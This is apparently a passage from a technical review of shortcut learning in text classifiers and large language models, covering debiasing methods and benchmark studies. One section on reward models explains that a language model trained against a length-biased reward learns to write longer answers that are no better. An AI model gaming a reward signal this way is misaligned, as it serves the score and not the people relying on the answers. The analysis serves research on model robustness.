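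Serrano and colleagues suspect that the models recovered the old correlations through word pairs. This is plausible, but they measured the word pairs in the data and did not test whether the retrained models relied on them. Some of the increase may also be noise, because a few heavily weighted examples can make a rare pair look unbalanced. Another possible cause is a lack of variety, since there are only 13 unusual "nobody" pairs and a model can memorise them however heavily they are weighted.

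The researchers conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their SNLI result is a limited test of this because the average imbalance fell by less than a third, though it fell more for the words they used to test the models.

### Writing counterexamples

New text can add variety that the training data lacks. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people edit texts just enough to change the label, then trained models on both versions. If an editor turns praise for a Spielberg film into criticism but keeps his name, the name appears once with each label.

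Gardner and colleagues worked out when edited texts are themselves free of artefacts. Let s be the probability that an edit changes the label, which they call edit sensitivity, and let e be the probability that it adds or removes a given word. For a task with two labels, the word is equally common with both labels in the edited texts if:

(1 + e)/s = 2

An edit affects few of the words in a vocabulary, so e is usually close to zero and s should be about one half. For example, suppose two thirds of the texts containing a word are positive, and the edits never touch the word. The positive share after editing is then:

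(2/3)(1 − s) + (1/3)s

This gives 1/2 when half of the edits change the label. If every edit changes it, the share is 1/3, so the edited texts have an equally strong artefact in the opposite direction.

Gardner and colleagues checked this on the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets described earlier. In BoolQ, (1 + e)/s averaged 1.94, close to the ideal. Many words favoured one answer in the original questions, but in the edited questions nearly all were within the range expected by chance. In IMDb, nearly every edit reversed the sentiment, so the ratio was close to 1, and the edited reviews showed as much imbalance as the originals.

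The IMDb result is less discouraging than it seems, because the condition applies only to the edited texts. In the example above, if a developer trains on equal numbers of originals and edits, and every edit changes the label, the combined split is even, since 2/3 and 1/3 average to 1/2. If only half the edits changed the label, the combined share would be 7/12.

Román Jaimes used this kind of pairing for SNLI, with GPT-5 mini rewriting the premises. Two language models had to approve each edit. This produced 14,631 edited pairs. Román Jaimes combined them with their originals and used them to further train an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. One version of the training used only this combined set. The other added an equal number of random SNLI examples, with a new sample for each pass through the data. Consistency again means classifying both the original and its edited version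 correctly.

| Training | SNLI accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Further training on the pairs only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Further training on the pairs and random SNLI examples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples reduced the drop from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the benefit. Román Jaimes attributes the larger drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on different data. The label mix may also have contributed, since only a sixth of the examples in the paired data are neutral.

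The consistency gain probably overstates how much the model improved. The 468 test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and that process never produced an edited pair with the label "neutral". A model could score higher by learning that premises in GPT-5 mini's style are never neutral, which would be a new shortcut. Testing on HANS or on human-written edits would help rule this out.

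Earlier results with edited data were mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that SNLI training data augmented with counterfactual edits did not yield better generalization than unaugmented data. Serrano and colleagues cite work by Joshi and He (2022) showing that edited data can strengthen other spurious correlations. For example, if editors usually reverse a review's sentiment by changing its adjectives, a model may learn to rely only on adjectives.

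### Keeping the ambiguous examples

Filtering removes examples that are too easy for a model, so nobody has to write new text. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) recorded a model's probability for the correct label after each pass through the training data. They called an example ambiguous if this probability varied a lot, and found that training on ambiguous examples improved performance on out-of-distribution tests.

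Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels among SNLI's ambiguous examples, then counted the words in them. Far fewer words were significantly linked to a label than in a random sample of the same size. The drop included words with slight imbalances as well as extreme ones, although the filter that selected the ambiguous examples used no list of suspect words.

The drawback is that filtering discards whole examples because of one easy clue. Almost every SNLI pair containing "nobody" is easy to classify from that word, so a strict filter could remove nearly all of them. The model would then have little chance to learn what the word means.

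### Product of experts

Some training methods keep all the data but change what the model learns from it. Product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) applied to dataset biases, starts with a simple model that can see only the suspected shortcut. For NLI, this could be a hypothesis-only model. While the main model trains, its probabilities are multiplied by those of the simple model and rescaled to add up to one:

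p(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_bias(label)

Training minimises the loss of this combined prediction. Developers then discard the simple model and use the main model alone.

Suppose that for an example containing "nobody", the simple model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the main model still gives each label one third. The combined probability of contradiction is 0.90. If that is the correct label, the error is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in standard training, so the main model learns little from the example. If the correct label is entailment, the error is 0.95 instead of 0.67, so the main model learns more than usual from an example the shortcut gets wrong.

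Developers don't have to label each example by hand, but they need to know enough about the shortcut to build a simple model that uses it and little else. If the simple model can also use genuine evidence, the main model gets less training signal from that evidence.

Mathew (April 2026) reported in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* that this training slightly lowered both accuracy on SNLI, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model, from 49.85% to 45.0%. The drop in agreement is the reported gain, but it needs a baseline, because even a perfect classifier agrees with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Only the lower figure is compatible with 45.0% agreement. At that accuracy, a perfect classifier would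 agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8% of the time, about as often as the retrained classifier did.

The method also differs from a true product of experts because Mathew gives an example less weight whenever the hypothesis-only model is confident, even when its guess is wrong. A "nobody" pair labelled entailment therefore loses weight, whereas a product of experts would make it count for more. Such exceptions are the most useful examples for unlearning the shortcut.

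### Training for the worst group

Group-robust training, known as group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), works directly on the groups where the shortcut fails. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) divided the training data into groups by label and suspect feature, and minimised the loss of the worst group:

minimise, over the model's weights, the largest average loss of any group

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, updates the model and repeats. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reviews are negative and mention Spielberg. Standard training gives them only 1% of the weight in the average loss, but if the model does worst on them, group-robust training concentrates on them until the model does worse on another group. However, a large network may memorise a group this small instead of learning a better rule from it.

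This method requires the most information, because developers must know the shortcut and mark whether it is present in every training example. They can mark "Spielberg" by searching for the name, but for CivilComments, paid raters had to mark which identities each comment mentioned.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the group labels. It trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. This assumes that the errors are mainly cases where the shortcut fails, but some will be mislabelled or unusually difficult texts, which also get extra weight.

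### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the genuine features, but give them too little weight in its final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). Developers train the model in the standard way, then freeze everything except the final layer. They run a set of examples with equal numbers from each group through the frozen network and fit a new logistic model to the resulting vectors.

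For BERT with two labels, retraining only the final layer means refitting about 1,500 weights instead of 110 million, so it is quick and doesn't need much data. Only the balanced set needs group labels. Retraining can't help if the frozen network never learned the genuine feature, because the new layer can only reweight what is already in the network's output vector.

### No method wins on both tasks

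Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods in 2026. They used the patterns that UNMASK had found and written as code instead of human annotations. They did not run group-robust training itself. The closest method they tried, SCER, combines a loss for the worst group with a constraint on directions in the model's internal vectors.

The table shows accuracy on HANS, whose sentence pairs share words but often differ in meaning, and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. "Reweighted product of experts" also gives more weight to examples with unusual combinations of pattern and label. "Balanced fine-tuning" trains the whole model, not just the last layer, on balanced groups. All figures are averages of three training runs.

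| Method | HANS, BERT (%) | HANS, RoBERTa (%) | CivilComments, BERT (%) | CivilComments, RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Reweighted product of experts | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
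| Last layer only | 51.3 | 75.1 | 71.8 | 72.1 |

The HANS figures for last-layer retraining come from a variant that uses a different penalty on large weights. The CivilComments comparison omits *Just Train Twice* because BERT made too few errors for the method to use.

The reweighted product of experts raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered scores on ordinary MultiNLI examples by at most 1.2 points. Its lead over the plain version is too small to be meaningful, because each version's HANS score varied by more than 4 points between runs. With reweighting, BERT still misclassified many non-entailed pairs. Its accuracy on them rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for simple word overlap, but only from 1.4% to 19.3% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of the premise's words.

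Last-layer retraining worked best on CivilComments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier result with hand-labelled groups was 70.1%, so patterns in code seem to be an adequate substitute for human annotation on this dataset. On NLI, the same method did not improve accuracy on HANS and lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples by 3.4 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of shortcut. Identity words mostly push predictions towards "toxic", and BERT's vectors already separate toxic comments from harmless ones well, so new final weights can correct the error. The NLI patterns are spread across three labels, which makes them harder to correct. This probably explains part of the reversal, but balanced fine-tuning, which could change all of BERT's weights, still gained only 4.4 points on HANS. Balancing groups by word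 overlap doesn't add sentences with the subject and object swapped, which HANS tests.

A model can therefore rely less on a pattern without learning the task. When the researchers edited patterns out of MultiNLI pairs, BERT's predictions shifted 62% less after last-layer retraining than before, but the model did no better on HANS. Lower confidence may explain part of this reduction, since the retrained model was also less accurate.

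### Who bears the cost

Retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by nearly 13 points but lowered its overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 92.6% to 91.0%. The standard model's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so the gain came from catching more toxic comments. Most comments are harmless, so the fall in overall accuracy suggests that the retrained model also flagged more harmless comments by mistake.

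Product of experts led to the opposite trade-off. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with three simpler ways of choosing suspect features, including a list of the ten words most associated with a label. For all eight identities, their patterns made the model more accurate on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. Its worst group was a toxic one, so its worst-group accuracy was lower, at 66.0% compared with 69.3% for the word list. A forum that mainly wants to stop flagging harmless comments about gay people might still prefer the model with the lower score.

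Accuracy can fall much further if the suspect features are genuine. The researchers also treated opinion words such as "excellent" and "stupid" as shortcuts in IMDb reviews. Retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.9%, but erasing the corresponding directions from the model's vectors lowered it to 72.2%.

### Looking for correlations that change

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't require developers to name the shortcut. They instead divide the training data into two or more sets, such as reviews from different websites. The method then penalises features whose link to the label differs between the sets. A common version minimises:

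Σ over sets [ loss on the set + λ · (slope on the set)² ]

The slope measures how the loss on that set would change if all the model's logits were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. It is positive if the model is too confident for that set and negative if it isn't confident enough. λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a director's name matches the label 70% of the time in one set and 90% in another set of the same size. When the name is the only evidence, standard training on the pooled data would give the matching label a probability of 0.8, or a logit of 1.39. The slope is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.14 in the first set and −0.14 in the second, so the method penalises the name in both. The slope is zero in both sets only if the logit is zero, which means the model ignores the name. An opinion word that matches the label 80% of the time in both sets has no penalty at a logit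 of 1.39, so the model can keep using it.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested this method on the nine planted correlations described earlier. They varied the strength of each correlation between two training sets and reversed it in the test data. The table shows the difference in accuracy compared with standard training, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for test data like the training data, and the second is for the reversed data.

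| Route | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label produces the word | −5.6 / +55.5 | −4.1 / +38.1 | −2.2 / +58.1 |
| Common cause | −3.6 / +13.7 | −11.7 / +45.5 | −2.2 / +6.9 |
| Selection | −5.5 / +17.7 | −4.5 / +8.0 | −7.8 / +49.2 |

The method gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when it didn't. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that ignores a useful correlation will do worse wherever the correlation still holds. The gains are close to a best case, because models that rely on a correlation do especially badly when it is reversed.

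The researchers also used a correlation they had not planted, between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training set and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession, then reversed the pattern for testing. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. For physicians and nurses it rose from 35.0% to 83.6%, and for attorneys and paralegals from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

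In a test with actors' names, the method's effect on overall accuracy depended on λ. With standard training, adding a name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy on film reviews by 18.6 points on average. Setting λ to 10 reduced this loss to 14.6 points and slightly improved accuracy on the test reviews as a whole. Setting λ to 100 reduced the loss to 4.9 points, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

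In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut and built training sets in which its strength varied. If the shortcut is equally strong in every set, the penalty can't distinguish it from a genuine feature. They cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that found little benefit when the sets were MultiNLI's genres, and more when the researchers built sets around a known bias. That fits the results from hypothesis-only models, which show that MultiNLI's artefacts are about equally strong across genres. So although the method doesn't require developers to name a shortcut, it may work well only if they know enough about it to choose the right sets.

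Fully fine-tuned models may benefit less from the penalty than the frozen DistilBERT used in these experiments, because a large network can keep the penalty low on its training data without learning a rule that holds on other data.

### Can balancing the data finish the job?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing the data can't solve the shortcut problem, because balancing single words leaves shortcuts in word pairs, while balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn. Serrano and colleagues' findings on word pairs show how correcting an imbalance at one level can make it worse at another.

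Filtering has the same problem in their view, because it depends on the model that does the filtering. A stronger model finds subtler correlations and removes more examples, until only those that no model can predict are left. They describe the result as an arms race. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense filtered this way, the best model at first scored 47%, but a later model reached 93%. On WinoGrande, another filtered test, the score rose from 79% to 90%. New datasets with stricter filters followed.

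These scores are weak evidence that the later models found new shortcuts, since better models could also have learned more of the task. The argument about word combinations is stronger, but it concerns removing every spurious correlation, and a developer may only need to remove the few that cause harmful errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. The CivilComments results support this, since the gains from last-layer retraining come from using a balanced set of examples.

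Their other objection, that balancing can remove useful defaults, matters less for a director's name, which a classifier can ignore without losing much.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather focus on training data that contains negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that a model learns when a word's usual meaning doesn't apply. They also expect models that can decline to answer to depend less on shortcuts. A model that must always choose a label does no worse by guessing from a weak correlation. If it can abstain, it passes the difficult texts to a person, who then has to read them.

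Schwartz and Stanovsky's most far-reaching suggestion is to stop fine-tuning on large labelled datasets wherever a language model can do the task from a few examples or none. This would avoid training the model on most of the artefacts that crowd workers leave in those datasets. As they acknowledge, the model could still pick up spurious correlations from the few examples it is given or from its pre-training data.

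## Shortcuts in large language models used as classifiers

A developer who follows Schwartz and Stanovsky's suggestion writes a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. The prompt describes the task, lists the labels and includes the text to classify. A large language model then outputs one of the labels. The model's weights don't change, so it can't learn from the developer's own reviews to associate "Spielberg" with praise.

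The model may have learned such a link earlier, though. In pre-training, it learned to predict the next token in a huge text collection, where some names and topics occur mostly in favourable or unfavourable passages. Its makers then tuned it to follow instructions, using data that can include the datasets a developer hoped to avoid. FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers, contains examples from Sentiment140, a set of tweets with sentiment labels, and from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. A model tuned on those examples has already learned from sentences that SNLI's crowd workers wrote. Many models are also tuned on people's preferences between answers. The prompt may also contain worked examples, which act as a tiny training set.

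Developers rarely have the data from the earlier stages, so they can't count how often a word occurs there with each label. They mostly have to edit the input and see whether the output changes.

### Examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled reviews, four positive and four negative. If a neutral word appears in two of them, the chance that both have the same label is 3/7, or 43%. For a word that appears in three, the chance is 1/7, or 14%. Eight reviews have many words in common, so some neutral words will probably appear under only one label by chance.

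In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that models tended to exploit spurious correlations in a prompt's examples on classification and extraction tasks. Larger models were more likely to do so, which surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that a model that is better at picking up the intended pattern from a few examples is also better at picking up an unintended one.

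Large language models can still rely on shortcuts after the tuning that follows pre-training. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan and colleagues), as evidence of this.

Larger models did not reliably avoid shortcuts when fine-tuned, either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three of Meta's Llama models on texts with planted cues. These included the word "honestly" and an opening sentence that named either a country or a city, with different places in the training and test data. They also had a language model rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For beer reviews, where the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth, they added a passage about its aroma with a matching rating.

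The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, before and after they reversed each correlation.

| Texts and planted cue | BERT (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 62.5 → 31.4 | 51.4 → 47.2 | 72.3 → 16.1 | 55.5 → 45.6 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 83.4 → 35.3 | 76.1 → 44.2 | 67.5 → 56.5 | 71.4 → 48.5 |
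| Emotions, country or city | 84.5 → 41.8 | 74.0 → 72.1 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 77.8 → 76.7 |
| Emotions, author's style | 64.2 → 19.2 | 57.3 → 25.9 | 49.6 → 15.7 | 56.9 → 20.2 |
| Beer, aroma rating | 90.5 → 69.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 | 78.8 → 69.9 | 66.7 → 44.1 |

The country or city had almost no effect on the Llama models, though it misled BERT badly. The author's style misled all four models. Llama 3 relied on the aroma passage more than the older and slightly smaller Llama 2 7B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may detect subtler features and so learn subtler shortcuts. The largest drop in the table, for Llama 2 13B on Yelp, was not statistically significant, so that model's scores probably varied a lot between runs.

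### Neutral texts labelled as opinions

If pre-training links a topic with good or bad feelings, a prompted model might label a text positive or negative merely because it mentions that topic. GPT-3.5 labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, on the grounds that the speaker was not looking forward to a new week of work or school.

This example comes from *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), which tested five language models on texts that people had labelled neutral. The texts were 7,323 tweets from the SemEval-2017 sentiment competition and 12,748 texts from Go Emotions. The paper averages each model's results over six prompts, which contained no examples and differed in wording and label order. The table shows how often each model wrongly chose "positive" or "negative".

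| Model | Tweets: positive (%) | Tweets: negative (%) | Tweets: total (%) | Go Emotions: positive (%) | Go Emotions: negative (%) | Go Emotions: total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.1 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 17.1 | 54.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | 26.5 | 75.7 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.6 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 10.6 | 80.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.5 | 21.9 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 75.5 |
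| Gemma 2 2B | 54.7 | 35.5 | 90.2 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 86.2 |

Models fine-tuned on each dataset did far better, with error rates of 27% on the tweets and 21% on Go Emotions. Choosing among the three labels at random would give an error rate of 67%, and the only large language model to do better than that was GPT-4 Turbo, on the tweets. Links between particular words and feelings are unlikely to explain all of the large language models' errors. These models seem to have avoided the neutral label in general.

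A fine-tuned model also has an advantage unrelated to shortcuts, because it has learned how a dataset's annotators distinguished neutral texts from mildly positive or negative ones. When Chen and colleagues applied the RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets to Go Emotions, its error rate rose to 57%. The two groups of annotators may have made this distinction differently, though Chen and colleagues take the increase as a sign that a bias from pre-training had re-emerged.

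The exact rates also warrant some caution. On a separate sample of 3,000 tweets, Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.59 for Llama 3 on the neutral label. A model that misses 75.7% of neutral texts can't have an F1 score above 0.39, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way.

Chen and colleagues looked for words associated with the errors using LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as family, work and money. For each category, they grouped texts by the share of their words in that category, then correlated this share with each group's error rate. DeepSeek labeled neutral texts negative more often when they contained more work words (a correlation of 0.77), and Gemma labeled them positive more often when they contained more leisure words (0.74). The researchers suggest that Go Emotions received more negative labels partly because it has more words about money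 and fewer about leisure.

Correlations between group averages overstate how well a word category predicts individual errors. Suppose one group of texts has few work words and a 60% error rate, while an equally large group has many work words and an 80% error rate. The correlation between work words and errors is exactly 1 across the two group averages, but only about 0.22 across individual texts.

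Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not show that the words caused the errors. Texts about work may contain more complaints that annotators overlooked. A stronger test would replace the work-related words while keeping the text neutral.

### Similar words, different meanings

Some developers use a language model only to turn texts into vectors, then train a small classifier on the vectors. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether such vectors reflect meaning or shared words. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that has similar words but a different meaning:

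- Original: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes"
- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes"

A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers ran this test at every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning. They also ran it at every layer of two models, based on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, that were trained specifically to produce text vectors.

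The general models made errors at every layer, though fewer near the top. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network. The specialised models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as "open" to "closed", or a relation, such as "inside" to "outside".

This is indirect evidence about classification. The distance between two vectors depends on all their numbers, while a trained classifier can give no weight to those that don't matter for its task. A pair could therefore fail the test and still get the right labels.

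The problem is more direct when software uses the distances as scores. BERTScore, for example, rates a summary by comparing token vectors. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that reused wording but did not summarise the article. BERTScore rated these texts at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model would generate the text, did so in 20%.

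### Sentence patterns as a clue to the subject

Instruction data often contains many questions built from the same few templates, so the grammar of a question can become a clue to its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models learn this clue. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The wording was vague. For example, in sentences about countries, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

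The researchers then asked the models for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern borrowed from another kind of fact. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Change to the wording | Usual pattern (%) | Borrowed pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
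| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84 | 50 |

The model gave the expected answer just as often when antonyms had changed the sentence's meaning, but lost about half its accuracy when only the pattern was wrong. Smaller versions showed similar drops. The training data linked pattern and subject perfectly, so the experiment shows that models can learn this shortcut but doesn't measure how common it is.

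Shaib and colleagues next looked for this shortcut in models they had not trained, using sentiment and inference tasks from FlanV2. They tried every template for the task on each text, calling a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it didn't. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the models again. On Sentiment140, OLMo 2 7B was 85% accurate with in-domain templates and 48% accurate with cross-domain ones. The figures were 69% and 36% for GPT-4o, and 100% and 44% for GPT-4o mini.

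These gaps are weak evidence of a shortcut. If a model answers wrongly with one template, it will probably do the same with a close copy, whatever the reason for the first error. Sorting the templates by whether the model succeeded would therefore produce a gap even without any link between grammar and subject. The results also seem to be based on very few texts, since GPT-4o mini's in-domain results on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one eighth.

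Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They think Llama 4's results on the inference task look more like memorisation. They did not test models that reason step by step before answering.

General sensitivity to wording could account for some of the gap. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity on six multiple-choice tests by making changes that left the correct answer the same, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. It reports the drop in score from the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the tests. Typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do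 better in normal use. Like the effect of typos in CheckList, these drops are a baseline that the effect of any supposed shortcut should exceed.

### Clues in preference data

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Developers train it on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, commonly with this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

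Here σ is the sigmoid function, so this is a logistic classifier applied to the difference between two scores. It can learn shortcuts just as the film-review model did. Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in two thirds of the pairs, and the model has no other evidence. The loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores higher by log 2, or about 0.69. A language model trained to get high scores would learn to write longer answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

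Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such clues by running the search and statistical filter from UNMASK on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers in six parts. In the part on safety, phrases from apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and answers containing them always had the same label. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, long or heavily formatted answers tended to be the rejected ones. Length also predicted the label, with an odds ratio of 2.0, in a part designed to have no such bias. Headings predicted the label in the part on factual accuracy. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the filter.

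An apology can be legitimate evidence that an answer is better, since the better answer to a harmful request may be a refusal. But a reward model that had learned only to detect the word "sorry" could also score well on items with such requests.

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for testing reward models, so the data developers train on may not contain these clues. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on them. They note that the results match earlier findings, including a link between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024.

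### Surface cues in frontier models

The best evidence on newer models used for classification comes from Fettach and De Bie's *BAIT* (2026). They asked six frontier models to find passages in news articles that could exploit a reader's cognitive biases. The models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4.

Two trained annotators marked nine kinds of passage in 50 articles, and Fettach settled their disagreements. Their guidelines required more than a surface cue. For example, quoting an expert counted as "authority bias" only if the expert's status took the place of evidence. "Negativity bias" applied only if the article gave bad news disproportionate weight, and "declinism" only if it idealised the past by leaving out the past's problems.

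With ten annotated articles in the prompt, the models were almost as good as people at naming the kinds of passage an article contained. Their F1 scores were between 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.75 when Fettach and De Bie scored one annotator against the other. The models were much worse than the annotators at finding the passages. The best model scored 0.22, and the annotators scored 0.50.

The models reported the three kinds with the most obvious cues too often:

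| Kind of passage | Articles, annotators | Articles, average model | Cue | Unmarked passages with the cue (%) | Random passages with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | 23 | 39 | Negative word | 59 | 20 |
| Authority bias | 19 | 30 | Expert, study or institution | 59 | 26 |
| Declinism | 6 | 10.5 | Reference to the past | 35 | 11 |

No annotator had marked any bias in 61% of the passages that the models selected for these three kinds of bias. In one article where annotators had marked no passages, all six models flagged a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias and a fact attributed to a public health agency as authority bias.

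Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to the cue rather than to what makes a passage manipulative. The death toll example fits that conclusion, but the cue percentages are not conclusive, because genuine cases usually contain the cue too. A model that responded to manipulation but had too low a threshold would also select many passages with negative words or experts. The two annotators also applied different thresholds, with one finding negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11. The models were at a further disadvantage because they received a one-line definition of each bias instead of the full guidelines. A more direct test would be to remove the cue from a passage and check whether the model still selects it.

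The results on shortcuts in prompts, neutral texts and sentence patterns come from older models, because *BAIT* did not repeat those experiments. Its example articles contained no planted shortcuts, and it did not test sentiment or vary sentence patterns.

### When a cue hides an unstated condition

In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking because they responded to the short distance and missed that the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this question to study how models respond when an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated condition. The task isn't quite text classification, but the models had to pick one of two fixed answers.

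The researchers first measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking at distances d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

For comparison, they asked the same question about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. Each model's car wash curve had nearly the same shape as its coffee shop curve, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. A model that applied the condition would favor driving to the car wash at every distance, so its car wash curve would be flat.

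The effects of the distance and the condition were therefore roughly additive, like those of "Spielberg" and "dull" in the invented film-review model. For six of the seven models, the short distance outweighed the condition at 100 metres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving because its baseline preference for walking was weak, but its preference still varied with distance.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the condition. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, so replacing it with a lamp reverses the right choice. Human raters confirmed that the edits changed the better answer. The table shows how often some of the ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, chose the action that the condition requires.

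| Model | Condition applies (%) | Condition removed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first on a test with only questions where the cautious option is necessary. But some of its correct answers reflect a general preference for caution, since it also chose the cautious option in 18% of cases where it was unnecessary. HANS avoids the same problem by including both sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one.

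Models still make the car-wash error. They chose correctly 73% of the time when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Changing the prompt helped little. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the necessary conditions before answering. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 4 points.

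In a final experiment, GPT-5.4 classified 480 answers as right or wrong. When the prompt contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it labeled all 480 correctly. The researchers then added a description of the hidden condition to the prompt, even for questions where the condition no longer applied. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong, although the prompt still gave the correct answer.
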